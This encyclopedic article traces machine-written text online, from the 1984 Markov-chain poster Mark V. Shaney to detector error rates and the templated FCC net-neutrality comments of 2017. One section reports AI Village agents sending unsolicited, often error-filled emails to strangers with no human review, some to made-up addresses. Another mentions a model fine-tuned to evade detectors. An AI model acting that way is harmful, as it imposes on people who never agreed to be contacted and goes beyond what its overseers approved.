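# Machine-written text in online discussion, from Markov chains to language models

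## Kinds of text generator and how detection is judged

Machine-written text is text worded by a program, whether or not a person requested or posted it. It has appeared in online discussion since at least 1984, when a program began posting to a singles group on Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web. Many readers thought a person had written its odd messages. Programs have since written forum replies, social media posts and public comments (called consultation responses in Britain) on government bodies' proposals. Forums and regulators tend to assume that a message expresses somebody's view. Whether that is true of a message written by a program depends on who sent it and why.

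### Three families of generator

A Markov chain generator picks each next word using only the last few words and counts of what followed them in some source text. Given a few hundred posts from a dating forum, it might produce a sentence like this invented one: "I have been divorced two years and the landlord is a very good listener if you like jazz or have a spare tyre." Any short stretch is plausible because a person once wrote something like it, but the whole sentence is incoherent because the program keeps no record of how it began.

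A template generator fills a fixed sentence frame with interchangeable phrases. As early as 1952, Christopher Strachey wrote a program for the Manchester Mark 1 computer that composed love letters by recombining stock words. In a campaign against a parking charge, a template might yield "As a worried resident, I urge the council to scrap this unfair scheme", and the next comment might replace "worried resident" with "concerned taxpayer" and "scrap" with "withdraw". Each comment reads well alone, and the frame becomes noticeable only when someone compares many of them.

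A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, a token being a word or part of one, and generates text by repeating the prediction. Its predictions can draw on thousands of earlier tokens, including the post it is answering and any instructions about tone. A typical reply is "Fair point about the cost, but when our town brought in the same charge the high street was busier within a month, so I'd give it a year." The reply is grammatical and on topic, but the town is invented. A second run would word the reply differently. Readers find no nonsense in such text, and a search for repeated phrases may find none either, so much effort has gone into statistical detection.

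### Who wrote it, who sent it, and whose name is on it

A complaint about "fake comments" can mean that a program wrote them, that a program submitted them, or that the name on them is invented or belongs to someone who never saw them. People often confuse these claims, but evidence for one is rarely evidence for the others.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) is a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Its advice on rulemaking, *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), treats comments that arrive in bulk, comments whose substance software generated, and comments filed under the name of someone who did not submit them as separate problems with different remedies. For bulk comments, it recommends software that groups duplicates, but notes that wide participation is not a problem in itself. For false attribution, it recommends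 letting people disown comments filed in their names.

Its advice on computer-generated comments is less precise. It suggests tools such as reCAPTCHA, which check whether a person is submitting the comment, not whether a person wrote it. These tools would let someone paste in a chatbot's paragraph but block a program that files letters written by humans. Even Randolph May, a senior fellow of the conference who took part in the drafting, blurred the categories. In an appended statement he wrote of "mass, computer-generated form comments" as one phenomenon, although a form letter drafted by a campaign's staff is human writing no matter how many copies are submitted.

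Each of the following cases has a different set of answers. "Bot" here means an account or program that posts or submits without a person acting each time.

| Case | Did a program write the words? | Did a program submit them? | Was the named author real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person posts a chatbot's answer from their own account | Yes | No | Yes |
| A bot ticks the boxes on a consultation form for invented respondents | No, there are no words | Yes | No |
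| A campaigner types in a form letter under a stolen name | No | No | The person exists but did not send it |
| A supporter clicks a button and a campaign's website files its standard letter | No | Yes | Yes |
| A language model runs a forum account with a made-up life story | Yes | Yes | No |

A detector judges from a text's wording alone whether a machine wrote it. It would pass the letter sent under a stolen name, which is probably the most serious abuse in the table, and flag a person who used a chatbot to say something they sincerely believe. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) makes a similar point about student essays. Each step from "this resembles machine text" to "a machine produced it", then to "this person used a machine", and then to "this person broke the rules" needs new evidence, and the text provides it for the early steps at most.

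### Error rates

Most detectors give each text a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of machine-written texts that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of human texts that it wrongly flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so the detector wrongly flags fewer human texts but misses more machine-written ones.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested detectors on 1,992 human passages, all from before 2020, and on an equal number of machine-written counterparts from each of four language models. With a threshold of 0.1 on its scale from 0 to 1, the commercial detector Pangram wrongly flagged 0.1% of the human passages and missed about 0.5% of those from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated the false flags and increased the misses only to 1.6%. At the same 0.9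 threshold, an older open-source detector built on the RoBERTa model caught 95% of GPT-4.1's passages but also flagged 90% of the human ones, so a true-positive rate is nearly useless without the false-positive rate.

How far to trust a flag depends on the two rates and on prevalence, the share of a body of text that is machine-written.

If 500 of 10,000 comments (5%) are machine-written, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,500 human comments will flag 450 machine-written comments and 95 human ones. About 83% of its 545 flags will be correct.

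If only 0.5% of the 10,000 comments are machine-written, the same detector flags 45 of those 50 and about 100 of the 9,950 human comments, so fewer than a third of its flags are correct. The detector's error rates are unchanged, but there are now many more human comments for each machine-written one.

In general, if p is the prevalence, T the true-positive rate and F the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is pT / (pT + (1 − p)F). For this detector, that share is below one half when prevalence is under about 1.1%. Schnell does the same calculation for a detector that is right 95% of the time on both human-written and machine-written essays. If 1% of essays are machine-written, only about 16% of its flags are correct, and if half are, 95% are correct.

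The same effect distorts estimates of how much machine-written text there is. In the 0.5% case, the detector flags about 1.4% of all comments, nearly three times the true figure. Subtracting F from the flagged share and dividing by T − F gives back 0.5%, but only if T and F are the right rates for the texts being studied, and they often aren't. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) measures T and F on separate data, because false positives depend on the kind of human writing and misses depend on which model generated the text. Thresholds set to flag 1% of human text on a benchmark flagged more than that in the study's control crawls of the web, although some of the excess may come from counting every flag there as an error.

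The best detectors have now improved enough to make the base-rate problem look almost solved. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested Pangram 4.1 and several general-purpose language models with a plain prompt. Pangram flagged none of 9,687 human documents and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one, while each caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Put Carbon's rates into the harder example and it gives about 48 correct flags and one wrong one. One of the paper's authors works at Pangram, but an outside test points the same way on false positives. Epoch AI, a research group, gave three commercial detectors 495 human passages, and Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them; Originality.ai flagged 19. (A detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.5% would still get through 495 independent passages without an error about one time in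 twelve, so the larger test carries more weight.)

These results are limited because the texts tested were longer than most online comments. The documents that Desai and colleagues used averaged 751 words, and Epoch AI's passages were about 500 words long.

### Why comments are hard material

The most basic difficulty is detecting short texts. "Thanks, that fixed it for me" could come from a person or a program, and no method can reliably tell which from the words alone. According to Schnell, if human and machine text are equally common, the lowest average error any detector can reach is exactly half the overlap between the two distributions of possible texts. More text never hurts the best possible detector and usually helps it.

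With a fixed threshold, a detector's false-positive rate also depends on the length of the text. Many detectors average some measurement over a text's tokens, and an average over ten tokens varies far more than an average over two hundred. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, show mathematically that if human text has the same average score at every length, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts at one length will flag 5% at half that length and 12% at a quarter of it. They also tested three training-free detectors on Wikipedia, news and Amazon reviews, setting each threshold for a 5% false-positive rate at 200 tokens. On passages of 10 tokens (seven or eight English words), the detector Binoculars, with its threshold unchanged, flagged 29% of human texts.

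The other two detectors erred in the opposite direction. Their scores for human text drop as the text gets shorter, so they flagged fewer than 2% of the 10-token human passages but missed machine-written ones. Resetting the threshold for each length corrects the false-positive rate, but short texts still contain little evidence. With the threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate, Binoculars caught 59% of machine-written texts at 200 tokens and under 11% at 10. In the example of 10,000 comments at 5% prevalence, the 10-token figures would mean about 53 correct flags and 475 wrong ones. One of the other detectors, which scores text by its log-likelihood under a language model, did worse than chance at that length, flagging 3.7% of the machine-written passages and 4.8% of the human ones.

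These are free, general-purpose methods, and detectors trained on the kind of text they will judge do much better. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had language models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in real threads, then trained classifiers on the pairs of human and machine messages. They report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, where 0.5 is chance. Their best classifier scored 0.92 on messages under 50 characters and 0.99 on those over 150, while Binoculars scored 0.62 and 0.78. The human messages in their data averaged 156 characters, perhaps 25 to 30 words.

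The classifiers performed much worse outside the data they were trained on. On real Twitter bots from 2023, none scored above about 0.72 on single messages. Averaging the scores of all of an account's messages raised the best classifier to 0.99, and twenty messages per account were enough for about 0.97. These bots were easy cases because they had revealed themselves in their own posts. Still, the large difference between judging a message and judging an account matters for comment pages, where a name may appear only once.

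Commercial detectors handle short text better than free ones, though less well than their headline figures suggest. On passages of under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram's false-positive rate was zero for blogs and news but 1.9% for Amazon reviews and 2.5% for restaurant reviews, the texts in their collection most like online comments. The samples were small, with 160 human passages in all. Pangram lowered its minimum length for a verdict from 75 words to 50 only in version 3.2, and the average message in the Reddit and Telegram data is still shorter than that.

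Comments are also informal, and their style varies widely from one place to the next. A detection threshold depends on assumptions about what human writing looks like. At 50 tokens, a single log-likelihood threshold that Janga and Zhan set on their pooled human text wrongly flagged 13% of the Wikipedia passages and under 1% of the news. The choice of method can matter more than the kind of text. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested several detectors on academic writing by non-native English speakers from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT could have been used. One detector flagged every document, while another flagged 0.2%.

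Human participants in the experiments of *When Detection Fails* (2025) also had assumptions. They expected machine-written tweets to be formal, neutral, grammatical and generic, and to overuse emojis and hashtags. But a careful human writer can fit much of that description, and a model trained to write like a social media user may fit none of it. The study's most evasive model, a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned, cut a detector's accuracy by nearly 30 points.

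Some comments mix human and machine writing. One person might ask a chatbot for a reply, delete half and add a joke, while another might write in a second language and have a model correct it. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites evidence that detectors do poorly when human and machine sentences alternate, when the segments are short, or when people have edited the machine's sentences. A comment can easily meet all three conditions. The strongest models that Desai and colleagues tested were right on at least 96% of fully machine-written documents in a sample of 860, but on only 77 to 81% of those in which a model had written up, reworded or polished a person's ideas.

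Part of that gap comes from a disagreement about which texts count as machine-written. The benchmarks behind those figures include any human text that has passed through a language model, and in the lightest case the model had changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing. Desai and colleagues decided that results under the two definitions could not be compared, so they did not score Pangram on edited text.

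## Mark V. Shaney, a Markov-chain poster on Usenet in 1984

In 1984, a program at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, began posting to the Usenet singles group net.singles as Mark V. Shaney, a pun on "Markov chain". It made its posts by recombining other people's. They covered dating, makeup and losing weight, and seldom ended on the topic they started with.

Accounts differ slightly on who built Mark V. Shaney. Dewdney's *Scientific American* column *A potpourri of programmed prose and prosody* (1989) credits Bruce Ellis with the program and Don P. Mitchell with the idea. *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* (2026), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, gives a fuller account in which Rob Pike designed the system, Ellis wrote the code, and Mitchell supplied the Markov program, which he had first shown the other two running on the text of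 the *Tao Te Ching*.

Pike had already tried the joke by hand in December 1981, when he set up a Usenet group called net.suicide as a forum for bad jokes. At its peak, nine of its ten frequent posters were invented characters. He deleted the group because keeping it going took too much work, but a program could do the writing instead.

Dewdney gives no reason for choosing net.singles beyond the comedy of having a program read what scientists, engineers, programmers and graduate students posted about dating and relationships, and then join in. The group also suited the method. Its members wrote in the first person, held strong opinions and told strangers odd things about themselves, so a non sequitur could pass for personality more easily than in a group about compilers.

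### How readers reacted

Some readers were furious. According to Dewdney, the serious users suspected satire and wanted someone to "pull the plug". Others asked, almost admiringly, whether this was a secret AI project being tested in human conversation. Dewdney thought a few might have taken Mark for a real and very disturbed person.

The best first-hand evidence that Mark V. Shaney fooled anyone is a single incident, though the usual account is that he fooled many readers. In May 2025 Dan Cross, a member of the Unix Heritage Society's mailing list, asked about a story he had heard, in which a reader was so upset by Mark's posts that they drove to Bell Labs from Ohio or somewhere in the Midwest to confront him. Cross already suspected that the story was apocryphal. Pike (2025), in *Mark V Shaney*, replied that it sounded like a corruption of something that happened at USENIX, a conference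 for Unix users. Some net.singles regulars were planning a dinner there, and someone asked Pike whether Mark was attending and would like to join them.

At least one reader seems to have thought Mark was a real person, unless the invitation was a joke. Pike recalled this some forty years later and was unsure who had been with him.

Nobody measured how the posts affected the discussion. The accounts mention irritation and amusement but no lasting harm. The posts gave Mark away because they made no sense, which a reader could see without any statistics.

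### The algorithm

The program has two jobs, building a table and walking through it:

1. Read the source text and store every run of three successive words. File the third word under the pair that came before it, and keep repeats.
2. Choose a starting pair.
3. Look up the words stored under that pair and draw one at random, in proportion to how often it followed.
4. Write the word down. The second word of the old pair and the new word now make up the current pair. Go back to step 3.

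A "word" here is anything between two spaces, so "cooks." and "cooks" are different words. *The Practice of Programming* (Kernighan and Pike, 1999), a textbook with a chapter on this algorithm, explains that keeping punctuation attached to words gives the output some grammar. Dewdney estimated that about half of Mark's sentences were grammatical.

The table below comes from the fourteen three-word runs in an invented source text of sixteen words: "I met a man who cooks. I met a dog who met a man I like."

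| Current pair | Words stored under it | Chance of each |
|---|---|---|
| I met | a, a | a: 1 |
| met a | man, dog, man | man: 2/3, dog: 1/3 |
| a man | who, I | who: 1/2, I: 1/2 |
| man who | cooks. | 1 |
| who cooks. | I | 1 |
| cooks. I | met | 1 |
| a dog | who | 1 |
| dog who | met | 1 |
| who met | a | 1 |
| man I | like. | 1 |
| I like. | (end of text) | 1 |

Start with "I met". Only "a" can follow, so the current pair becomes "met a", where there is a choice. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and takes "dog" if the number is below one third and "man" otherwise. Suppose it draws 0.2 and takes "dog". The next three words can only be "who", "met" and "a", which brings the program back to "met a". Another low number gives "dog" again, and again "who met a". This time it draws 0.7 and takes "man". After "a man" it draws "who", and after that only "cooks." is possible:

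> I met a dog who met a dog who met a man who cooks.

Every run of three words in that sentence occurs in the source, but the full sentence does not. From this start, the program would produce it about once in 27 attempts (1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3 × 1/2). With more low draws, the program would add more dogs to the sentence.

Mark's program was probably this simple, although Language Log doubted it because Markov language models of the period used Good-Turing estimates, which set aside some probability for word runs that the source doesn't contain. Dewdney described a plain table of the words that follow each pair, and Kernighan and Pike's textbook program uses one too. Their preface thanks Mark V. Shaney alongside human colleagues. A program can generate text without Good-Turing estimates, using only word runs from the source. The estimates matter most when a program has to score a text somebody else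 wrote, because one unseen phrase would otherwise give the whole text a probability of zero.

### Why the thread breaks

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and also worked at Bell Labs, had generated similar text for his 1948 paper on communication. In the section *Series of Approximations to English*, he noted that his samples had reasonably good structure out to about twice the range used to build them. Mark used runs of three words, so by Shannon's rule, stretches of about six words should look fine.

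One of Mark V. Shaney's best-known lines is "I spent an interesting evening with a grain of salt". Presumably one person had written about an evening with a companion and another about taking something with a grain of salt, and the program switched from one to the other at "with a". Each half is ordinary English, but the program chose each word using only the previous two, so it could not detect the mismatch.

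Programming Praxis' *Mark V. Shaney* (2009) reproduces a longer sample in which the program loops back to the same word pair, as in the dog example. Mark wore "a dress skirt a day for one week", did somebody one better, and then wore a dress skirt a day "for a 2 year relationship". The program reached the pair "day for" twice, and the pair had at least two successors, "one" and "a".

Over a paragraph the subject drifts because nothing holds it in place. A message of 16 November 1984, ten days after the US presidential election, began with Ronald Reagan and his opponent Walter Mondale, moved on to the price of steamed dumplings, and ended with a man whose modem rang 1,440 times a day. It seemed topical because people in the source posts were discussing the election. (Published samples also flatter the program. Dewdney said that he was quoting some of the "more thoughtful" comments.)

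The obvious remedy is a longer context. If the program uses three words to choose the next, "who met a" can lead only to "man", so the chain of dogs is impossible. But if it uses four, each run of four words in the sixteen-word text occurs only once and has only one possible next word, so the program can only copy the text from wherever it started.

Kernighan and Pike describe the same tradeoff for real texts. A shorter prefix gives less coherent prose, and a longer one tends to reproduce the input verbatim. They judged two words a good compromise for English. More source text helps, but not nearly enough, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million possible pairs and a trillion three-word sequences, and no newsgroup contains more than a tiny fraction of them.

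Language models avoid this trade-off because they don't look up counts. They learn patterns from many similar contexts, so they can continue a passage that has never occurred before. Scientific American's *A Random Walk through the English Language* describes what the language model GPT-3 learns as a gigantic Markov chain that picks each word based on the previous 500. This is a fair description of the procedure, since the model also predicts a word, appends it and repeats. But nobody could build that chain by Mark's method of counting, because almost every run of 500 words occurs only once.

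Unix veterans on the same mailing list also argued about this. Wilson (2025), in *On the unreliability of LLM-based search results*, called a language model "pretty much just a much-fancier and better-automated descendant of Mark V Shaney". Another member, who posts as andrew (2025), replied that the models of two or three years earlier had been better than Mark, though not overwhelmingly, but that those days were long past. Wilson is right that the two are related, but the relation is a poor guide to what current models can do.

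### Before and after Mark

Nothing in the algorithm was new in 1984. The Russian mathematician Andrei Markov had applied his chains to text by 1913, when he counted letters in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* by hand and found that a consonant was followed by a vowel 66.3% of the time, and a vowel by another vowel 12.8% of the time. Shannon used such statistics to produce text. In the version of his method that Scientific American describes, a player notes two letters from a random page, searches another book for the same two letters, writes down the next character, and repeats with the newest two. This picks each character in proportion to how often it follows the previous two, without any counting. Using words instead of letters, Shannon produced phrases such as "frontal attack on an English writer".

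People began using computers for the method surprisingly late. The earliest clear case in *A Brief History of Markov Chains* is a 1976 textbook by William Bennett, who mentioned neither Shannon nor Markov. The science writer Brian Hayes popularized Bennett's work in 1983. In 1984, the year Mark V. Shaney began to post, Hugh Kenner and Joseph O'Rourke published the source code of their generator, Travesty, in the computing magazine *Byte*, so anyone with a home computer could make this kind of nonsense. Ellis and Pike added an audience of people who had come to talk to one another and had no reason to expect a program.

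Spammers also used Markov generators, which gave them paragraphs that looked real enough to get past a filter, according to The Ghost in My Machine (2016), a blog that mentions the practice only in passing and gives no figures. A filter that blocks repeated messages fails if every message is different, and one that looks for suspicious words is less effective when they are mixed with many ordinary ones. The generated text did not have to make sense, because no person had to read it. Its statistical regularities can also give it away, and later detectors used n-gram statistics.

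On Reddit, Markov-chain posters became a form of openly labeled entertainment. Know Your Meme's *Subreddit Simulator* dates the launch of r/SubredditSimulator to 6 June 2015. A Reddit administrator known as Deimorz created the subreddit (one of Reddit's topic forums), where only bots could post. By that September it had more than 250 bots, each drawing on a different subreddit.

The tone of the bots' posts depended on their sources. In the launch week, users were protesting new anti-harassment rules and the banning of several forums by flooding Reddit with abuse of fat people and of its chief executive, Ellen Pao. Vice's *Even the Bots on This Reddit Simulator Are Full of Hate Today* reported that the simulator promptly filled up with the same material.

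In the notes to the *SubredditSimulator* code, Deimos (2015) warned that such bots could annoy real users if released "into the wild", and said that the program was deliberately hard to set up. Another Markov bot, *User_Simulator*, had already spread through ordinary subreddits. When summoned, it imitated any Reddit user from their last 1,000 comments, and its replies collected nearly 74,000 upvotes in a few weeks, according to The Daily Dot. People evidently enjoyed nonsense they had asked for, about someone they knew, from an account with "simulator" in its name. The serious users of net.singles had not asked for Mark V. Shaney's posts, which did not imitate anyone they knew and came from an account that was not labelled as a simulator.

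A successor, r/SubSimulatorGPT2, replaced the Markov chains in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. (Engadget's *This AI-powered subreddit has been simulating the real thing for years* (2019) confused the two projects and said the older one used neural networks.) In *What is this?*, the subreddit's introductory post, its creator explains how the model learned to hold something like a conversation. The creator collected up to about 500,000 comments from each subreddit and trained a copy of GPT-2 further on each collection. Each comment in the training text began with the identifier of the comment it answered and ended with its own, so that the model could learn which comment replied to which. To generate a reply, the creator gave the model the original post and the comment above.

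Mark's algorithm drew on the group's posts in bulk and could not answer any one of them. The GPT-2 threads contained replies but usually became less coherent as the replies went deeper. Later language-model accounts posted among people in ordinary forums, without a label.

### Pike and the AI Village

On Christmas Day 2025, Pike received an email thanking him for more than four decades of work on computing. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's language models, sent it as part of the AI Village. In this project, the non-profit Sage gives several agents a computer each, a group chat and a shared goal. The goal that day was to do random acts of kindness.

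Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed the episode from the project's public logs. The agent found Pike's address in the record of a code change he had made to the Go programming language, logged the discovery, and sent the message about six minutes later. Pike was the third recipient, after the designers of two other programming languages. The email stated that an AI system had sent it.

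Pike responded to the email on the social network Bluesky with a string of obscenities, and wrote that he could not remember the last time he was this angry. He accused the people behind such systems of wrecking the planet, spending trillions on equipment nobody could recycle, and blowing up society, then having their machines thank him for striving for simpler software.

Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, had a narrower objection, which was that the project let agents send unsolicited messages to strangers without human review. During a two-week period earlier that year, its agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most contained errors, and many never arrived because the agents had made up the addresses. After the complaints, Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, said the team had told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email.

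Language Log sympathised with Pike, but added that "in fairness" he had helped to build one of the first systems to spread "AI slop" into the real world, more than four decades earlier. The comparison is partly fair. Both projects showed people machine-written text they had not asked for, and the AI Village was more honest, since Mark posted under a human-sounding name. But Mark was one poster in one newsgroup, while the agents could look up almost anyone and write to them by name. The email to Pike praised the books he wrote with Brian Kernighan, including *The Practice of Programming*, whose third chapter teaches readers to build a Markov text generator.

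## Template comments to the US communications regulator, 2017

In May 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcasting and internet services in the United States, proposed to repeal its rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all data alike. The FCC had adopted the rules in 2015, under President Barack Obama. Its new chairman, Ajit Pai, and the broadband industry wanted to return to the "light-touch" regulation of earlier years.

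US agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and take public comments before adopting it. This proposal drew about 22 million comments. (Published totals range from 21.7 million to nearly 24 million, partly because researchers collected the comments over different periods.) An earlier net neutrality proposal, in 2014, drew nearly four million. Some of the increase came from ordinary publicity. In a Pew Research Center study, *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality*, Hitlin, Olmstead and Toor (2017) counted more than 2.1 million comments in the five days after the comedian John Oliver defended the rules on television and asked viewers to write in.

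The FCC also let outsiders connect their own software to its filing system. An advocacy group's website could file a prewritten letter under a supporter's name, and anyone else with a list of names could do the same. Most of the resulting letters were easy to group by their shared wording. *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* (Technology Policy Institute, 2017) identified 90% of a sample using 25 phrases. But about 1.3 million comments, all supporting repeal, had no long phrase in common.

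### How a template multiplies

Quartz (2017) printed several of these comments. One included the sentence "I strongly urge you to undo President Obama's decision to take over broadband," and another included "I want to urge the commissioners to overturn Obama's order to control the Internet." Both sentences make the same demand, with its parts in the same order. The table uses phrases from the published examples to reconstruct the kind of template behind them, with three choices in every slot.

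| Slot | Choices |
|---|---|
| Opening | I strongly / I want to / I'd like to |
| Request | urge / ask / encourage |
| Addressee | the FCC / the commission / the commissioners |
| Action | undo / overturn / rescind |
| Whose policy | President Obama's / Tom Wheeler's / the previous administration's |
| Kind of policy | plan / order / decision |
| What it does | to take over / to control / to regulate |
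| Object | broadband / the web / the Internet |

A program that independently fills each of the eight slots with one of three choices can write 3^8 = 6,561 versions of this sentence, such as "I'd like to ask the commissioners to rescind Tom Wheeler's plan to regulate the web." In the real comments, the number of choices varied by slot. The Technology Policy Institute counted six slots in one sentence, with 3, 2, 4, 5, 3 and 4 choices, which allow 1,440 versions.

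If the 1.3 million comments had used a single sentence with 6,561 versions, each version would have appeared about 200 times on average. The full comments were several sentences long, though, and Quartz counted about 20 variable chunks. With three choices for each chunk, there would be 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, versions.

Jeff Kao, the data scientist who found the template, reported that some of the texts appeared twice and none more often. A program drawing 1.3 million comments at random from 3.5 billion possible texts would produce about 240 identical pairs by chance, and probably no text three times. If real people had chosen their own words from menus, some texts would probably have appeared many times, because many people would have left the suggested wording unchanged.

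Some comments in favor of keeping the rules also used templates. Kao found a set of about 100,000 of them, and the Technology Policy Institute's search for one such template returned 325,498 comments.

### Kao's analysis

Kao published his method on HackerNoon in November 2017, three weeks before the commission voted. He disclosed that he had once been a summer law clerk for Mignon Clyburn, a Democratic commissioner who opposed the repeal. He also posted his data and code so others could repeat the work.

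He first removed exact duplicates using a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. Identical texts always give the same string, and texts that differ by even a comma almost always give different ones. Counting strings is much faster than comparing 22 million comments with one another. Removing the duplicates left 2,955,182 distinct texts, but many were still the same letter with a different signature or a few changed characters.

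Next Kao converted each comment into numbers using ready-made word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, computed so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. "Overturn" and "rescind" are close together, and both are far from "pizza". Kao averaged the vectors of all the words in a comment to get one vector per comment. Replacing one word in a 50-word comment moves the average by a fiftieth of the difference between the two words' vectors, and that difference is already small for synonyms.

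He then clustered the comments, grouping those whose vectors lay close together. In the first pass, he removed the tight, obvious groups, including the templated comments, which left about two million texts. In the second, he ran a clustering algorithm on a sample of 100,000 and used the result to assign each remaining comment to one of the looser groups or to none. The two passes produced nearly 150 clusters, ranging in size from dozens of comments to millions.

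The comments in the largest pro-repeal cluster were all different, but their tone and argument hardly varied, whereas other clusters repeated the same language. Kao lined up the matching phrases using regular expressions, which are search patterns that can list alternatives for each position in a text. About 1.3 million comments matched the resulting template.

String matching had missed the template comments because it compares characters or words, and the template changed those. The two sentences from Quartz share only four words ("I", "urge", "to" and "Obama's"), no two of them in a row, so a search for repeated phrases finds none. Hitlin and colleagues used a looser measure, which scored the similarity of two texts from 0 to 1 and treated them as the same comment at 0.95 or above. It could match two letters with their sentences in a different order, but in one of their examples a single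 extra sentence pushed a short comment below the threshold. Averaged vectors are much less sensitive to wording. Pattern matching identifies the template precisely, but someone has to know the template before writing the pattern, and Kao learned it from the cluster.

The method uses an average, which ignores word order, and it could put two strangers' comments in the same cluster if they made the same short argument in ordinary words. It also doesn't prove that a program wrote the comments, and Kao called his explanation only the most likely one. The method worked because every comment made the same argument in the same order. A language model can vary both, and the comments that GPT-2 later wrote on a Medicaid proposal did not share a template like this.

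### Which comments should count?

Kao found that fewer than 800,000 comments, 3 to 4% of the total, belonged to no cluster and had no duplicate. Hitlin and colleagues defined unique comments differently and put their share at 6%, or about 1.3 million. Kao read a random 1,000 of the unique comments he had identified and found three that clearly favoured repeal, so he estimated that 99.7% supported the existing rules. The corrected confidence interval is 99.12% to 99.90%. His first interval extended above 100% because the usual approximation fails for proportions that high.

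Singel (2018), in *Filtering Out the Bots*, matched 646,041 of these comments to congressional districts and found strong support for net neutrality in both Republican and Democratic districts. Singel started from Kao's set, so this result does not independently confirm the 99.7% figure.

The Technology Policy Institute came to a very different picture by filtering on email addresses instead. About nine million comments used ten domains belonging to a service that supplies throwaway addresses, with roughly 900,000 from each, and more than 95% of them opposed repeal. The result depends almost entirely on the filter:

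| Comments counted | Against repeal | For repeal |
|---|---|---|
| All comments, from the institute's sample | 61% | 39% |
| The same sample without the throwaway addresses | 32% | 68% |
| Comments outside every cluster, from Kao's sample | 99.7% | 0.3% |

The institute's filter removed most of the fakes on one side and left the other side's in place, so its second row is weak evidence of public opinion. Kao's filter removed form letters from both sides, including any that people had signed sincerely. His figure describes only people who wrote their own comments, who are not a representative sample of the country either. The institute reported that unique comments in its sample generally favoured repeal too, which contradicts Kao's finding. Kao's result is easier to trust because he read his thousand comments and posted them with the exceptions marked, whereas the institute sorted comments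 by characteristic phrases.

### Timing, names and the Attorney General

The FCC recorded the second each comment arrived. Hitlin and colleagues found nine occasions when more than 75,000 comments arrived in the same second. The largest batch, 475,482 comments at 2:57:15 p.m. on 19 July, consisted almost entirely of variations on a letter for net neutrality from the website battleforthenet.com. The three largest batches supported the net neutrality rules, and the other six opposed them. One of those six, on 24 May, contained 86,237 comments, no two exactly alike, with openings such as "I am a voter worried about regulations on the Internet" and bodies that matched the template.

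Software clearly filed these batches, but a website that collects signatures for a week and uploads them together would produce the same pattern. Hitlin and colleagues saw nothing inherently wrong with bulk filing, and added that a third party might have used a group's letter without the group's knowledge.

The names and email addresses were better evidence of abuse. Almost 17,000 comments listed the author as "Net Neutrality", and 7,513 used the address example@example.com. The filing system was supposed to verify email addresses, but only 3% of comments definitely went through the check. Stolen names are harder to spot because they look normal. The simplest test is to ask their owners, as The Wall Street Journal did for comments to several agencies, including the FCC. According to Brookings, 41% of the Journal's 19,000 responses came from people who said they had never submitted the comment.

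The fullest account of who was responsible came in May 2021 from the office of New York Attorney General Letitia James, which had obtained internal documents from the campaigns (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*, Associated Press). The office found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. Broadband for America, an industry group whose members included AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign against net neutrality that produced more than 8.5 million of them, or about 50 cents each. A 19-year-old in California sent more than 7.7 million supporting net neutrality under invented names. The office could not trace another 1.6 million comments supporting net neutrality, many of which gave addresses outside the United States.

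The industry campaign hired lead generators, firms that collect consumers' details for marketing, to recruit willing commenters with prizes such as gift cards. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) describes how the firms instead made up responses and attached the names of real consumers who had not agreed. One firm copied the names from stolen data posted online. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, though she reported that the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs. Three of the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million.

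Arbel does not say whether Kao's 1.3 million comments were part of that campaign. Even if all of them were, they would make up only about 15% of its fakes. Kao had suspected several million more, but those looked like ordinary form letters, and only records of how the firms had obtained the names could show whether they were fake.

Someone who reads a form letter, agrees with it and signs it has commented as genuinely as someone who writes a page. The most common comment, with 2.8 million copies, was a form letter from battleforthenet.com. Nina Mendelson, a senior fellow of the Administrative Conference of the United States, points out that companies hire lawyers to draft their comments and everyone still treats the views as the company's. The Technology Policy Institute applies the same reasoning to templates, provided that a real person chose the words and signed their true name. Subtracting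 the 18 million fakes from the 22 million comments leaves about four million, several times Kao's 800,000, so most of the genuine comments were probably form letters.

### Whether the number of comments matters

Pai argued that the fakes had made no difference. In letters to senators who had asked the FCC to delay the vote (FCC, 2018), he wrote that the commission does not decide "merely by tallying the comments on either side". He added that it had never verified identities and had not relied on comments that stated only support or opposition.

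The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal rulemaking, requires agencies to consider the "relevant matter presented" in comments, and courts expect a reply to any comment that raises a significant issue. An agency would have to respond to one engineer's letter showing that a rule would not work, but a million more copies would not add to that duty. Marcum and Paine, who both handled public comments as federal officials, note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the Act does not require agencies to consider the number of comments.

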